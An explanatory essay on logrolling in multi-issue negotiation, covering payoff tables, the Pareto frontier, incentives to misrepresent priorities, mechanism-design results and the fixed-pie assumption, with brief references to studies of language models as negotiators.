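# Logrolling in negotiation: why trades across issues are hard to find, and how to test language models on them

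## What logrolling is, with a worked example

In logrolling, each side gives way on an issue it cares little about in return for getting its way on one it cares about more. This requires at least two issues and two parties who rank them differently. For example, a job candidate may badly want to work from home, while the employer worries mostly about the wage bill. If the candidate accepts a lower salary and the employer allows more days at home, both can do better than if they had met halfway on each issue.

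Pruitt (1983), in *Achieving Integrative Agreements*, lists logrolling as one of five methods of reaching agreements that reconcile the parties' interests and give high joint benefit. The other four are enlarging the resources being divided, giving the losing side something unrelated in return, reducing the burden that one side's success places on the other, and devising a new option that serves the main interests behind both sides' demands. Reducing the burden or devising a new option usually requires some knowledge of why each party wants what it asks for. Logrolling requires less knowledge, often only which issue each party ranks higher.

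But negotiators often miss such trades, and so do language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested six models of the GPT-4 generation in bargaining games and found that they had the most trouble with games that left room for cooperation.

### Where the word comes from

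The name is usually traced to settlers on the American frontier, who helped one another roll felled timber. The word had a political sense by 1821. *"log-rolling", 1821 (antedates 1823)* (Berson, 2012) cites a Baltimore newspaper from March of that year in which a member of Congress complained of a "kind of log rolling" between the friends of a bankruptcy bill and those of a land bill. Bartlett's 1848 *Dictionary of Americanisms*, quoted in the slang-dictionary entry *Log rolling*, gives a fuller example in which a member from St. Lawrence wants a plank road, a member from Onondaga wants a bank charter, and each agrees to vote for the other's bill.

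Such trades arise because a vote counts the same however much the voter cares. In the chapter *Simple Majority Voting* of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that a passionate opponent of a measure and a lukewarm supporter could therefore both gain from an exchange. In their model of how vote trading can go wrong, a hundred farmers vote on repairs to local roads, each of which serves four or five farms. If the farmers vote on each repair separately and selfishly, every repair fails. Once they trade votes, the repairs pass, but any 51 farmers can push part of the cost onto the other 49, and the township spends too much. A negotiation between two parties avoids this problem if the deal affects nobody else, because either party can refuse it.

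Bargaining researchers had adopted the word "logrolling" by 1970, when Froman and Cohen's *Compromise and logroll* compared the efficiency of the two processes.

### Issues, packages and payoffs

An *issue* is one item to settle, with a set of options. A *package* is a proposal that names one option for every issue. Suppose an employer and a candidate are negotiating two issues, salary and remote days per week. Each issue has five levels, from 0 (the lowest salary, or no remote days) to 4 (the highest salary, or four remote days), so there are 25 possible packages.

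A *payoff table* lists the points a negotiator gets for each option of each issue. Normally each side sees only its own table, and its *counterpart*, the other party, sees only the other one. Here are both:

| Level | Salary: employer | Salary: candidate | Remote days: employer | Remote days: candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 75 | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
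| 3 | 25 | 30 | 10 | 75 |
| 4 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 100 |

The payoffs are *additive*: a package is worth the sum of its options' points. If x is a package and x₁, x₂ and so on are the options it names, a party's payoff is

U(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₘ(xₘ),

where u₁ is that party's table for issue 1, u₂ its table for issue 2, and m the number of issues. With salary at level s and remote days at level r, the employer gets 140 − 25s − 10r and the candidate gets 10s + 25r.

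Research on automated negotiation often uses additive payoffs. *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020) uses a version that splits each table into a weight for the issue and a score for the option. The weight is the issue's priority. The employer has 100 points at stake on salary and 40 on remote days, so salary carries about 71% of the weight and remote days about 29%. The candidate's percentages are reversed. A *priority ranking* keeps only the order (salary first for the employer, remote days first for the candidate).

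If payoffs are additive, the choice on one issue doesn't change what another is worth. A candidate's payoffs are not additive if, for example, they would value a home-office allowance only if the job included remote days.

Each party also has a *walk-away value*, which is what it gets if there is no deal. Negotiation textbooks often call this the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". A self-interested party refuses any package worth less. Experimenters set this value in different ways. In the games of Davidson and colleagues, both sides get zero if they fail to agree. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of language models bargain over a job offer. The employer had another applicant and the candidate had another offer, each worth 4,500 points.

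### Three ways to settle the same two issues

The obvious compromise is to split both issues in the middle, at level 2. The employer gets 50 + 20 = 70 points and the candidate gets 20 + 50 = 70. This looks fair, since each side concedes half of what it asked for on each issue.

Suppose the candidate instead accepts the low salary in exchange for all four remote days. The employer gets 100 for the low salary and nothing for remote days. The candidate gets nothing for salary and 100 for remote days. Each now has 100, which is 30 more than under the compromise. The whole gain comes from their different priorities, since the salary and remote days available to divide haven't changed.

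The same difference can work against them. If they had traded the other way, with the top salary and no remote days, each would have won the issue it cares less about and scored 40 points. So a pair that trades across issues without knowing who values what can end up with far fewer points than a compromise would give them. If each had a walk-away value of 50, both would do better with no deal.

The *joint payoff* is the sum of the two sides' payoffs, which is 140 for the compromise, 200 for the good trade and 80 for the bad one. This sum is meaningful only if both tables use a common scale. Tripling every number in the candidate's tables doesn't change how the candidate ranks the 25 packages, but it does change which package has the highest joint payoff. That package is now the top salary with four remote days, worth 420 to the candidate and 0 to the employer.

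### The Pareto frontier

The *Pareto frontier* is a yardstick that does not depend on scale. It is the set of packages that nobody can improve for one side without making the other worse off. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when an offer is off the frontier, the parties could move to another package without either of them conceding anything. The compromise at 70 each is off the frontier, because four packages are better for both sides. One of them, salary level 1 with three remote days, gives 85 each.

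There is a simple way to trace the frontier. Start from the employer's favourite package, with the lowest salary and no remote days, where the employer has 140 points and the candidate has none. The employer then concedes one level at a time, always on the issue where the candidate gains most per point that the employer loses. A remote day costs the employer 10 points and gives the candidate 25, or 2.5 points gained per point lost. A step up in salary costs 25 and gives 10, or 0.4 per point. So the employer should concede all the remote days before touching the salary:

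| Salary level | Remote days | Employer | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 130 | 25 |
| 0 | 2 | 120 | 50 |
| 0 | 3 | 110 | 75 |
| 0 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 75 | 110 |
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 120 |
| 3 | 4 | 25 | 130 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 140 |

These nine packages are the whole frontier. Each of the other 16 has a salary at level 1 or higher and three or fewer remote days, so there is room to lower the salary by one level and add one remote day. With that swap, the employer gains 25 points on salary and loses 10 on remote days, while the candidate loses 10 on salary and gains 25 on remote days. Both end up 15 points better off, so none of the 16 is on the frontier, and repeating the swap always leads to one of the nine. Within the nine, every step down the table helps the candidate and hurts the employer, so no package is better than another for both.

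*Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) uses the same rule for issues that the parties can divide at any point. A negotiator who must leave the counterpart a certain total concedes first on the issue where they lose the fewest points for each point the counterpart gains, then on the issue with the next smallest loss, until the total is reached. The paper compares this to the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most value into a bag of limited capacity. When issues have fixed levels, the rule can skip some frontier packages if the steps on one issue are much larger than those on another, though that does not happen here.

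Walk-away values reduce the number of frontier packages that both parties would accept. If each party could get 50 points elsewhere, five of the nine packages would remain, from two remote days at the lowest salary to four remote days at salary level 2. The employer gets 120 points at one end of that range and 50 at the other, so the parties still have a lot to bargain over after they find the frontier.

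### Creating and claiming value

Richard Walton and Robert McKersie separated these two sides of bargaining in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), which they based on close study of transcripts from talks between unions and employers. Fells (1998) summarizes the distinction in *Overcoming the Dilemmas in Walton and McKersie's Mixed Bargaining Strategy*. Distributive bargaining assumes that one party can gain only at the other's expense, while integrative bargaining assumes that negotiators can reconcile their interests if they are open and work together. The book also covered how the parties shape each other's attitudes and how each side bargains within its own ranks. McKersie later said in Walsh's *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years* that those parts were probably what was new in the book.

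David Lax and James Sebenius introduced the terms *creating value* and *claiming value* in 1986. Creating value means raising the two sides' combined payoff, and claiming value means taking a larger share of it. In the job example, moving from the compromise at 70 each to the trade at 100 each creates value. If the employer then takes back one remote day, the payoffs become 110 and 75. The employer has claimed 10 points, and the candidate has lost 25.

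A single proposal can both create joint gain and claim most of it. An employer who goes straight from the compromise to the lowest salary with three remote days offers the candidate 75 points instead of 70 and collects 40 extra points itself. Walton and McKersie thought few labor negotiations were purely one or the other, and Fells reports that they worried negotiators might be unable to separate the search for joint gain from the fight over shares. Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar (2015), in *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management*, complain that too many authors treat distributive and integrative bargaining as a choice between bad and good, when Walton and McKersie had a spectrum in mind.

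### Distributive, integrative and compatible issues

Researchers who write payoff tables have carried the vocabulary over from ways of bargaining to the issues themselves. The hiring negotiation that Sehgal and colleagues used, an adaptation of a teaching case called New Recruit, has seven issues and contains every kind. Salary is *distributive*, which means that the sides want opposite things and have equal stakes:

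| Salary | Manager | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 4,800 | 0 |
| $33,000 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| $39,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| $41,000 | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| $44,000 | 0 | 4,800 |

Every row adds up to 4,800, so on this issue alone there is nothing to create.

An issue is *integrative* when the sides want opposite things but have different stakes, so that a trade can help both. In New Recruit the start date matters more to the manager and vacation matters more to the candidate:

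| Start date | Manager | Candidate | Vacation | Manager | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 1 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 days | 1,200 | 0 |
| Aug 15 | 3,000 | 300 | 2 days | 900 | 1,000 |
| Sep 1 | 2,000 | 600 | 5 days | 600 | 2,000 |
| Sep 15 | 1,000 | 900 | 7 days | 300 | 3,000 |
| Oct 1 | 0 | 1,200 | 10 days | 0 | 4,000 |

Choosing the middle option for both start date and vacation gives each party 2,600 points. An August 1 start with ten days of vacation gives each party 4,000. Salary and remote days in the worked example have the same structure.

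On a *compatible* issue the sides want the same thing and need only notice it. The budget for professional development is one; these are its four highest options:

| Development budget | Manager | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 600 | 1,500 |
| $1,500 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| $2,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| $2,500 | 1,800 | 3,000 |

A candidate who assumes the manager wants to save money might ask for $1,500 as a reasonable middle figure, which would leave both worse off.

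Sebenius argued in 2015 that no issue is distributive or integrative in itself, because negotiators can turn even a division of money into joint gain by linking it to another issue. Indisputably's *Symposium Book Club*, a discussion on a blog about dispute resolution, summarizes his argument. The New Recruit tables support this. If the salary drops from $39,000 to $33,000 and vacation rises from five days to ten, the manager gains 1,200 points on salary and loses 600 on vacation, while the candidate loses 1,200 on salary and gains 2,000 on vacation. Salary is distributive when taken alone, but here the lower salary compensates the manager for the extra vacation, and both sides are better off.

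Usage also varies between papers. Davidson and colleagues call an issue "distributive" if interests conflict on it, and use "integrative" for a whole game in which the players weight the issues differently. In their example, Alice and Bob share a pizza. Alice is much hungrier than Bob and slightly prefers a thin crust, while Bob loves a thick one, so Bob can give up some slices in return for the crust he likes. They would call the number of slices a distributive issue in an integrative game, but under the definitions above it is an integrative issue. The trade is the same either way, but results on "distributive issues" from different studies may refer to different kinds of issue.

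### Why the arithmetic is easy

Someone who could see both payoff tables could find the best package one issue at a time. Because payoffs are additive, the package with the highest joint payoff combines the options with the highest joint payoff on each issue. For salary, the two sides' points add up to 100, 85, 70, 55 and 40 as the level rises from 0 to 4, so the best level is 0. For remote days, the sums are 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100, so the best level is 4. These ten additions identify the trade worth 100 points to each side without comparing all 25 packages.

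The work saved by choosing issue by issue grows quickly with the number of issues. New Recruit has 75,000 possible packages but only 35 options across its seven issues. Anyone with both payoff tables can, in a few minutes by hand, add the two parties' points for each option, pick the option with the highest total on each issue, and reach the highest possible joint payoff of 23,800 points.

This shortcut doesn't work when issues are interdependent, meaning that one choice changes the value of another. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) represents the links between such issues as a network and turns the search for efficient packages into the problem of dividing that network into parts, which needs its own algorithms. Neither the salary and remote days example nor New Recruit needs such methods.

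The arithmetic is easy, so something else must make these trades hard to find. There are four main explanations. First, honesty is risky, because a candidate who admits that remote days matter most gives the employer a reason to demand large concessions in return. Second, negotiators may hold the *fixed-pie assumption*, the belief that on every issue whatever one side gains the other must lose, so they see no reason to look for a trade. Third, the search itself may be hard, because negotiators see only their own points and must find a good package among many by exchanging offers and hints. Fourth, language models may work out what the counterpart cares about but fail to use that knowledge in their offers.

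## First view: private information makes honest trading risky

One explanation for missed trades is that honesty is risky. An employer and a candidate are unlikely to agree on low pay and four remote days unless at least one of them learns what the other values, and whoever reveals their priorities first may get a worse deal. If so, negotiators who settle for the compromise may understand logrolling well and still have good reason to keep quiet.

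The psychologist Harold Kelley described two such dilemmas in a 1966 classroom study of negotiation. The dilemma of honesty is how much to reveal, since a negotiator who reveals everything risks being exploited but is unlikely to reach a good agreement by revealing nothing. The dilemma of trust is how much to believe, since a negotiator who believes everything is easy to cheat but can't learn what the counterpart wants by believing nothing. In *Persuasive Communication in Functional Organizations* (1968), Kelley traced the conflict to relationships that are partly cooperative and partly competitive. The parties need accurate information to serve the interests they share, but competition gives each a reason to distort the truth, and each knows that the other has the same reason.

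In 1986 Lax and Sebenius called the tension between creating and claiming value the *negotiator's dilemma*. Harvard's Program on Negotiation explains in *The Negotiator's Dilemma* that if you share your priorities, the other party may take advantage of you, but if you conceal them, you will probably miss some of the available value or reach no deal.

### How a lie pays in the salary example

If the candidate admits that remote days matter most, the employer can hold one back, as in the earlier example of claiming value. The candidate may well accept, because the deal is still worth 75 points to them, compared with 70 for the compromise.

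Now suppose the employer is the honest one and admits that salary comes first. The candidate falsely claims the same priority, then "gives up" half the salary range in return for all four remote days. At salary level 2 with four remote days, the candidate gets 120 points and the employer gets 50. If the candidate had told the truth, both sides could have had 100 points each.

An employer who checked its own payoff table would notice that 50 points is less than it would get from the compromise, and might refuse. A less greedy lie is harder to catch. If the candidate asks for salary level 1 with four remote days, the employer gets 75 points and seems to come out ahead, because the deal would be worth only 65 points to the candidate under the claimed priorities, although it is worth 110 under the real ones.

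The employer can tell the mirror image of the first lie, claiming that remote days matter most and "giving up" half of them for the lowest salary. If both lie about their priorities and the trade follows their statements, they end up with the bad trade (top salary, no remote days) and score 40 each:

| | Employer honest | Employer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate honest | 100 each | Candidate 50, employer 120 |
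| Candidate lies | Candidate 120, employer 50 | 40 each |

Each side would like to be the only liar, because lying to an honest counterpart gains 20 points while lying to another liar loses 10. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating is the better choice whatever the other player does.

If neither side can predict the other, they reach a balance when each is honest one time in three. Let p be the chance that the counterpart is honest. Honesty then brings 50 + 50p points on average and lying brings 40 + 80p, and the two are equal when p is 1/3. Each side then averages about 67 points, slightly less than the 70 from the compromise. So these two negotiators would do better not discussing their priorities than having a conversation in which both are free to lie.

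### Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem

Private information can block good deals even between perfectly rational bargainers. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for a seller with one indivisible object and a buyer who might pay money for it. They made these assumptions:

- Each party knows what the object is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other.
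- The two values are independent. Each can fall anywhere in a known range, and the ranges overlap, so neither party can be sure in advance that a sale makes sense.
- Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain.
- Either party can refuse to take part if, knowing their own value, they expect to lose.
- No outsider subsidizes the deal.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that the object is sold if and only if the buyer values it more than the seller does.

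The proof covers every possible bargaining procedure. For any procedure, a go-between could ask both parties for their values in confidence, play the strategies that rational players with those values would use, and impose the result. Neither party would gain by lying, because the go-between would then play a strategy suited to someone with different values. It is therefore enough to study go-betweens to whom both parties would tell the truth. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no such go-between can arrange every worthwhile sale without losing money or leaving someone better off not taking part.

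For example, suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The subsidy needed to make every worthwhile sale happen averages $16.67 per pair of buyer and seller, which equals the average gain per pair from those sales. Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. In one such procedure, both parties name a price in secret and trade at the average of the two prices if the buyer's is higher. A seller who values the object at $40 will ask for about $52, and a buyer who values it at $60 will bid about $48, so they miss the sale, though both would have gained by trading at $50. Over all pairs, this procedure misses seven out of every sixteen worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get about 84% of the possible gain.

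The theorem depends on the assumption that values can fall anywhere in the range. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Every worthwhile sale then happens at a fixed price of 2 that either side can refuse.

The theorem doesn't settle the case for logrolling, because it concerns a single good. Each party's private information is one number, which the seller has reason to overstate and the buyer to understate. With two issues, a party that exaggerates its interest in one may have to give way on the other. The parties in the theorem also miss sales because they can't be sure that any deal is worthwhile. But if the employer and the candidate both have walk-away values of zero, no package is worse for either than no deal. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) extends the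 model to two assets, with a private value for each asset and for the pair, and finds that efficient trade can be possible when the assets differ.

### How linking issues limits lying

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that the inefficiency caused by private information almost disappears when the same parties settle many similar decisions together. In their first example, two people must choose between options a and b. Each person prefers a or b, either strongly (a difference of 2 points) or mildly (a difference of 1), and all four possibilities are equally likely. If they disagree, the one who cares more should win. But on a single decision both would claim to care strongly, so they can do no better than vote and toss a coin when they disagree.

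With two decisions, each person can instead name the one they care about more. They can name only one, so exaggerating how much they care about one decision means giving up the chance to name the other.

The same idea works in theory for salary and remote days. Suppose each party privately cares more about one of the issues, with 100 points at stake on it and 40 on the other. Each names an issue. If they name different ones, each gets its way on the issue it named. If they name the same one, they settle both issues at the midpoint. A candidate who cares more about remote days then does better by telling the truth, which earns 100 points instead of 70 if the employer names salary, and 70 instead of 40 if the employer names remote days. The earlier lie fails because a candidate who names salary can't also get all the remote days.

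For larger numbers of decisions, Jackson and Sonnenschein give each person a budget of claims:

1. Start from how often each preference occurs. In the voting example, each of the four occurs a quarter of the time.
2. Each person states a preference on every decision, but must use each of the four statements on exactly a quarter of the decisions.
3. The parties settle every decision as if all the statements were true.

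Suppose someone cares strongly about one decision, worth 2 points to them, and mildly about another, worth 1 point, and considers claiming the reverse. On average, people get their way seven times in eight when they claim a strong preference and five times in eight when they claim a mild one. Honest claims therefore bring 2 × 7/8 + 1 × 5/8 = 2.375 points. Reversed claims bring 2 × 5/8 + 1 × 7/8 = 2.125 points, because they use the strong claim on the decision that matters less.

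The budget sometimes forces a lie, because someone who feels strongly about most of the decisions will run out of strong claims. With K decisions, the share of forced lies is on the order of 1/√K, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many decisions. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, loosened one bound in the original paper, but the share of lies still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows. For two-party bargaining, *A note on linked bargaining* refines the claims the parties can make, which speeds up convergence to efficiency from a polynomial to an exponential rate.

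Jackson and Sonnenschein also apply the budget to trade between a buyer and a seller. Suppose the pair have many goods to trade, and each good is equally likely to have any of five values to the seller. The seller must then claim each value for a fifth of the goods. The buyer faces the same kind of limit. As the number of goods grows, the share of correct trading decisions approaches one, even though Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out full efficiency for a single good.

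Few negotiations meet the conditions for this result. The decisions must be independent copies of one problem, and each party's total payoff must be the sum of its payoffs from each decision. Whoever sets the budget must also know how often each preference occurs, but an employer may have little idea how many candidates put remote days first. New Recruit has only seven issues, and their payoff tables differ.

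Someone whose preferences turn out to be unusual may lose from the whole arrangement and want to leave. Jackson and Sonnenschein let people reject the entire set of outcomes after seeing it, but not individual outcomes. If people could reject individual outcomes, in some settings they could profit by lying selectively and rejecting the outcomes where the lie hurt them.

Finally, someone, perhaps a mediator, has to enforce the rule, because in an ordinary negotiation nobody can forbid a change that both parties want. In the two-issue version, a candidate who falsely names salary ends up in the middle on both issues, with 70 points. The candidate can then suggest moving to salary level 1 with four remote days. That raises the employer from 70 to 75 and the candidate from 70 to 110, so both have reason to agree, and the candidate gains from the lie after all. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992), in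 *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, found more generally that when preferences on several issues are private, keeping people honest usually requires some outcomes that both sides would want to change afterwards, and the chance to renegotiate makes honesty harder to sustain.

### Bargaining over whole packages

Later work replaces the enforced budget with ordinary offers, so nobody has to design the procedure around how often each preference occurs. *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016) assumes that the parties know enough about the total gain available, though not about what each item is worth to the other. If they can also make a rich enough set of offers, every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own) leads to an efficient agreement.

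The salary example shows why knowing the total could help. Suppose both sides know that the best package is worth 200 points in total, but the employer doesn't know which package it is. The employer can let the candidate choose any package worth at least 100 points to the employer. Seven packages qualify, and the candidate's favourite of these is the lowest salary with four remote days, worth 100 points to each side. The employer doesn't need to believe anything the candidate says about priorities. A candidate who says none of the packages is any good must be bluffing, since the employer knows that one of them gives the candidate 100 points. Without knowing the total, the employer couldn't be sure the candidate was bluffing.

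Two laboratory studies support this more hopeful view. *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2025) combined theory with experiments on bargaining over several goods where the maximum total gain was known, and concluded that efficient trade is possible despite a great deal of private information, provided the negotiation procedure is rich enough. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) found that bargainers often traded the efficient set of issues without information about individual ones, but that good agreements depended heavily on being able to trade issues in bundles. More information raised the agreement rate when there was little to gain, though it could also backfire by encouraging people to take more risks.

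So efficient trades can still happen despite private information if the total is known. But in a job negotiation, neither side may have any idea how much a good deal could be worth.

### How often people lie, and whether it works

People sometimes misrepresent their priorities. *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy* (O'Connor and Carnevale, 1997) found that participants in a laboratory study pretended to disagree on a compatible issue in 28% of negotiations, so that they could trade a fake concession for a real one. In New Recruit, for example, a manager could pretend to dislike the $2,500 development budget, then "concede" it in return for a salary cut from $39,000 to $33,000, gaining 1,200 points without giving anything up.

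Some participants misstated their preference, while others kept quiet when the counterpart offered what they already wanted. This misrepresentation led to favourable outcomes. Negotiators used it more when they had individualistic motives and less when both sides recognized their common interest.

Lies about priorities can also make an unequal deal look fair. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) studies the "fixed-pie lie", in which a negotiator claims to have the same priorities as the counterpart. The less greedy lie in the salary example is one example. The fixed-pie assumption makes this lie easy to believe. The lie is the best possible one for a negotiator who knows the counterpart's ranking of the issues and wants the deal to look fair, provided that payoffs depend only on how each side ranks the issues and every issue has the same number of levels.

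Gratch and colleagues then showed 75 people a scripted negotiation over a basket of fruit and asked whether they would accept the final offer. Everyone saw the same offer, but the counterpart's statements differed. When the counterpart told the fixed-pie lie, 88% accepted, compared with 58% when the counterpart was honest and 56% when the counterpart asked questions but revealed nothing. People who heard the truth could see that the counterpart was keeping most of the gain from the trade, and they rated the offer as less fair. The experiment shows that honesty can hurt a negotiator who wants a large share, though the participants were only imagining the negotiation and might have bargained differently with their own money.

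Lying is riskier if the counterpart can check. In experiments that Kelley described in 1968, a shuffled deck determined on each trial whether the participant or a partner deserved a reward. The experimenters had programmed the partner's actions, and only the partner could see the cards for free. The participant could take the partner's word or look at the cards, at a cost to both. When the cards favoured the participant, the partner lied 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, depending on the condition. Lying seemed to benefit the partner only at the 25% rate, and only against people who had been trusting from the start. Participants whose partner was dishonest at first also stayed suspicious after the partner had become completely honest. A job candidate's private priorities are much harder to check than a playing card, and a single negotiation gives the employer less time to become suspicious.

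A negotiator can still test a claim. Gratch and colleagues suggest offering a different package that would be just as good for the counterpart if the claim were true. Suppose the candidate claims to care mainly about salary and asks for salary level 1 with four remote days. The employer could offer salary level 3 with no remote days. Under the candidate's stated priorities, this offer is worth 75 points instead of 65, so a truthful candidate should be pleased. The lying candidate would drop from 110 points to 30 and refuse. The employer would lose only 10 points if the candidate accepted.

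### Revealing priorities through offers

That test works because offers reveal priorities. If a negotiator keeps giving way on salary but never on remote days, the counterpart can infer that remote days matter more to them, even if they never say so, by comparing what they asked for with what they could have asked for.

Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, argue that this gives people who don't trust each other another way to reach good deals. They combined 42 samples, covering 1,728 pairs or groups of negotiators. Multi-issue offers correlated with higher joint payoffs (0.31), and single-issue offers with lower ones (−0.23). The link with multi-issue offers remained after they controlled for how much information the parties shared openly. These correlations don't prove that the offers caused the gains, since a pair that already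 sees a good trade will naturally make multi-issue offers.

Their own experiment bears more directly on the view that fear of exploitation is the main obstacle. They told some pairs of Chinese students that their counterparts had answered an earlier questionnaire honestly, and told others that their counterparts had concealed or exaggerated some facts. The less trusting pairs used multi-issue offers more, but average joint payoffs were almost identical, at 4.66 with high trust and 4.65 with low trust. However, participants' own ratings of trust differed only slightly between the two groups (3.36 against 2.92), so the result doesn't show what would happen between people who expect to be cheated.

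A negotiator can also offer several packages at once, all worth about the same to themselves, and let the counterpart choose. These are called *multiple equivalent simultaneous offers*, or MESOs. For example, the employer might offer the lowest salary with four remote days, worth 100 points to the employer, or salary level 1 with two remote days, worth 95. A candidate who puts remote days first gets 100 points from the first package and 60 from the second. A candidate who puts salary first, with the stakes reversed, gets 40 and 45. The two candidates would choose different packages, so the employer can infer from the choice which issue matters more to the candidate.

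If the choice is final, a candidate who wants to hide a preference for remote days has to give up 40 points. If bargaining continues, the candidate can praise the second package without losing points and hold out for something better. The employer also reveals information, because a candidate who knows that the employer values the packages about equally can infer that one step of salary matters more to the employer than one remote day.

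*Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments comparing opening with MESOs to opening with one package. Negotiators who made several offers got better outcomes for themselves because recipients saw the offers as a more sincere attempt to agree. The offers also created a more cooperative climate. Joint payoffs rose as well, but Yao and colleagues describe that effect as "largely mixed across studies". Leonardelli and colleagues attribute the joint gain to chance, because several packages are more likely than one to include a good starting point for the recipient. That could happen even if the person making the offers learned nothing about the recipient's priorities.

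## Second view: negotiators assume their interests are opposed

The second explanation is that many negotiators, unlike those who hide their priorities for fear of exploitation, don't notice that a trade might be possible. They make the fixed-pie assumption, which means they expect the counterpart to want the opposite of what they want on every issue and to care about each issue as much as they do. Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, counts this among the most destructive assumptions people bring to a negotiation.

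In a review of negotiation research, De Dreu (2014) traces the assumption to egocentrism. People tend to think they see the world as it is and that any reasonable person would see it the same way. When they know nothing about a counterpart's priorities, they assume those priorities match their own. A candidate who cares most about remote days therefore supposes that the employer also cares most about them, but wants fewer.

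### How the assumption hides a trade

Suppose the candidate in the salary example thinks this way. To guess the employer's payoff table, the candidate turns their own upside down:

| Level | Salary: employer's real points | Salary: candidate's guess | Remote days: employer's real points | Remote days: candidate's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| 1 | 75 | 30 | 30 | 75 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
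| 3 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If these guesses were right, all 25 packages would have a joint payoff of 140 points. The lowest salary with four remote days is worth 100 points to each side, but the candidate thinks it is worth only 40 to the employer. The candidate prefers this package but has no reason to expect the employer to agree. An employer who makes the same mistake thinks it is worth only 40 to the candidate. So both may settle for the compromise, each thinking the package they preferred was too much to ask for.

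The assumption also removes any reason to concede on one issue rather than another, because every point the candidate gives up, on salary or on remote days, seems to earn the employer exactly one point.

The fixed-pie assumption does more harm than simple ignorance because it makes negotiators confident in a wrong answer. A candidate who doesn't know which issue the employer puts first might think it equally likely that the employer has 100 points at stake on salary and 40 on remote days, or the reverse. That averages 70 points on each issue. By this estimate, the employer gets 70 points from either the compromise or a trade that combines the lowest salary with four remote days. The candidate gets 70 points from the compromise and 100 from the trade, and would therefore try the trade first.

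The assumption that interests are opposed is sometimes right. In New Recruit, for example, the two sides' interests would be opposed if they were negotiating only the salary. The assumption becomes a mistake when people carry it over to negotiations with several issues, because the two sides are unlikely to rank all the issues alike.

### How researchers measure it

The standard method is to give negotiators a copy of their own payoff table with the points removed, ask them to fill in the counterpart's points, and compare their estimates with the counterpart's real table. In the example above, the candidate's guesses are wrong by 60, 45, 30, 15 and 0 points on salary and by the same amounts on remote days, for a total error of 300 points.

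A total like this can combine two different mistakes. One is misjudging priorities. The candidate here knows which way the employer wants each issue to go but not how much each one matters to the employer. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, call this the *fixed-sum error*. The other, which they call the *incompatibility error*, is thinking that the sides disagree on an issue where they want the same thing. A New Recruit candidate makes it by supposing that the manager would like a smaller budget for professional development. Thompson and Hastie found that the two errors appeared to be unrelated, so a negotiator who avoids one may still make the other. Someone who misjudges priorities needs to find out what to exchange, while someone who misses a compatible issue only has to ask for what they want.

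Some scoring methods don't distinguish these beliefs. In *Emotions as strategic information* (Pietroni, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2008), participants played a seller of computers negotiating over a monitor and a hard disk, each with nine levels of quality. The seller could earn up to 17 points on the monitor and up to 33 on the hard disk. Participants filled in the buyer's points, and the researchers subtracted these from the participant's own points at each level, then added up the differences. In their worked examples, the positive and negative differences cancel, so someone who fills in a mirror image of their own table scores zero. The researchers took any higher score as a sign that the participant saw room for a trade.

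This method works for beliefs about priorities. The seller's points add up to 81 across the nine monitor levels and 153 across the nine disk levels. A participant who thinks the buyer has the opposite priorities, with up to 33 points on the monitor and 17 on the disk, is 72 points away from zero on each issue. But a participant who thinks the buyer wants exactly the same levels, for exactly the same points, scores zero, so the method would record a belief in identical interests as a belief in completely opposed ones.

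Pietroni and colleagues also asked four direct questions, such as which issue had the highest priority for the buyer, with answers from 1 (the monitor) to 7 (the hard disk). These questions are easier to interpret, but they too cover only priorities.

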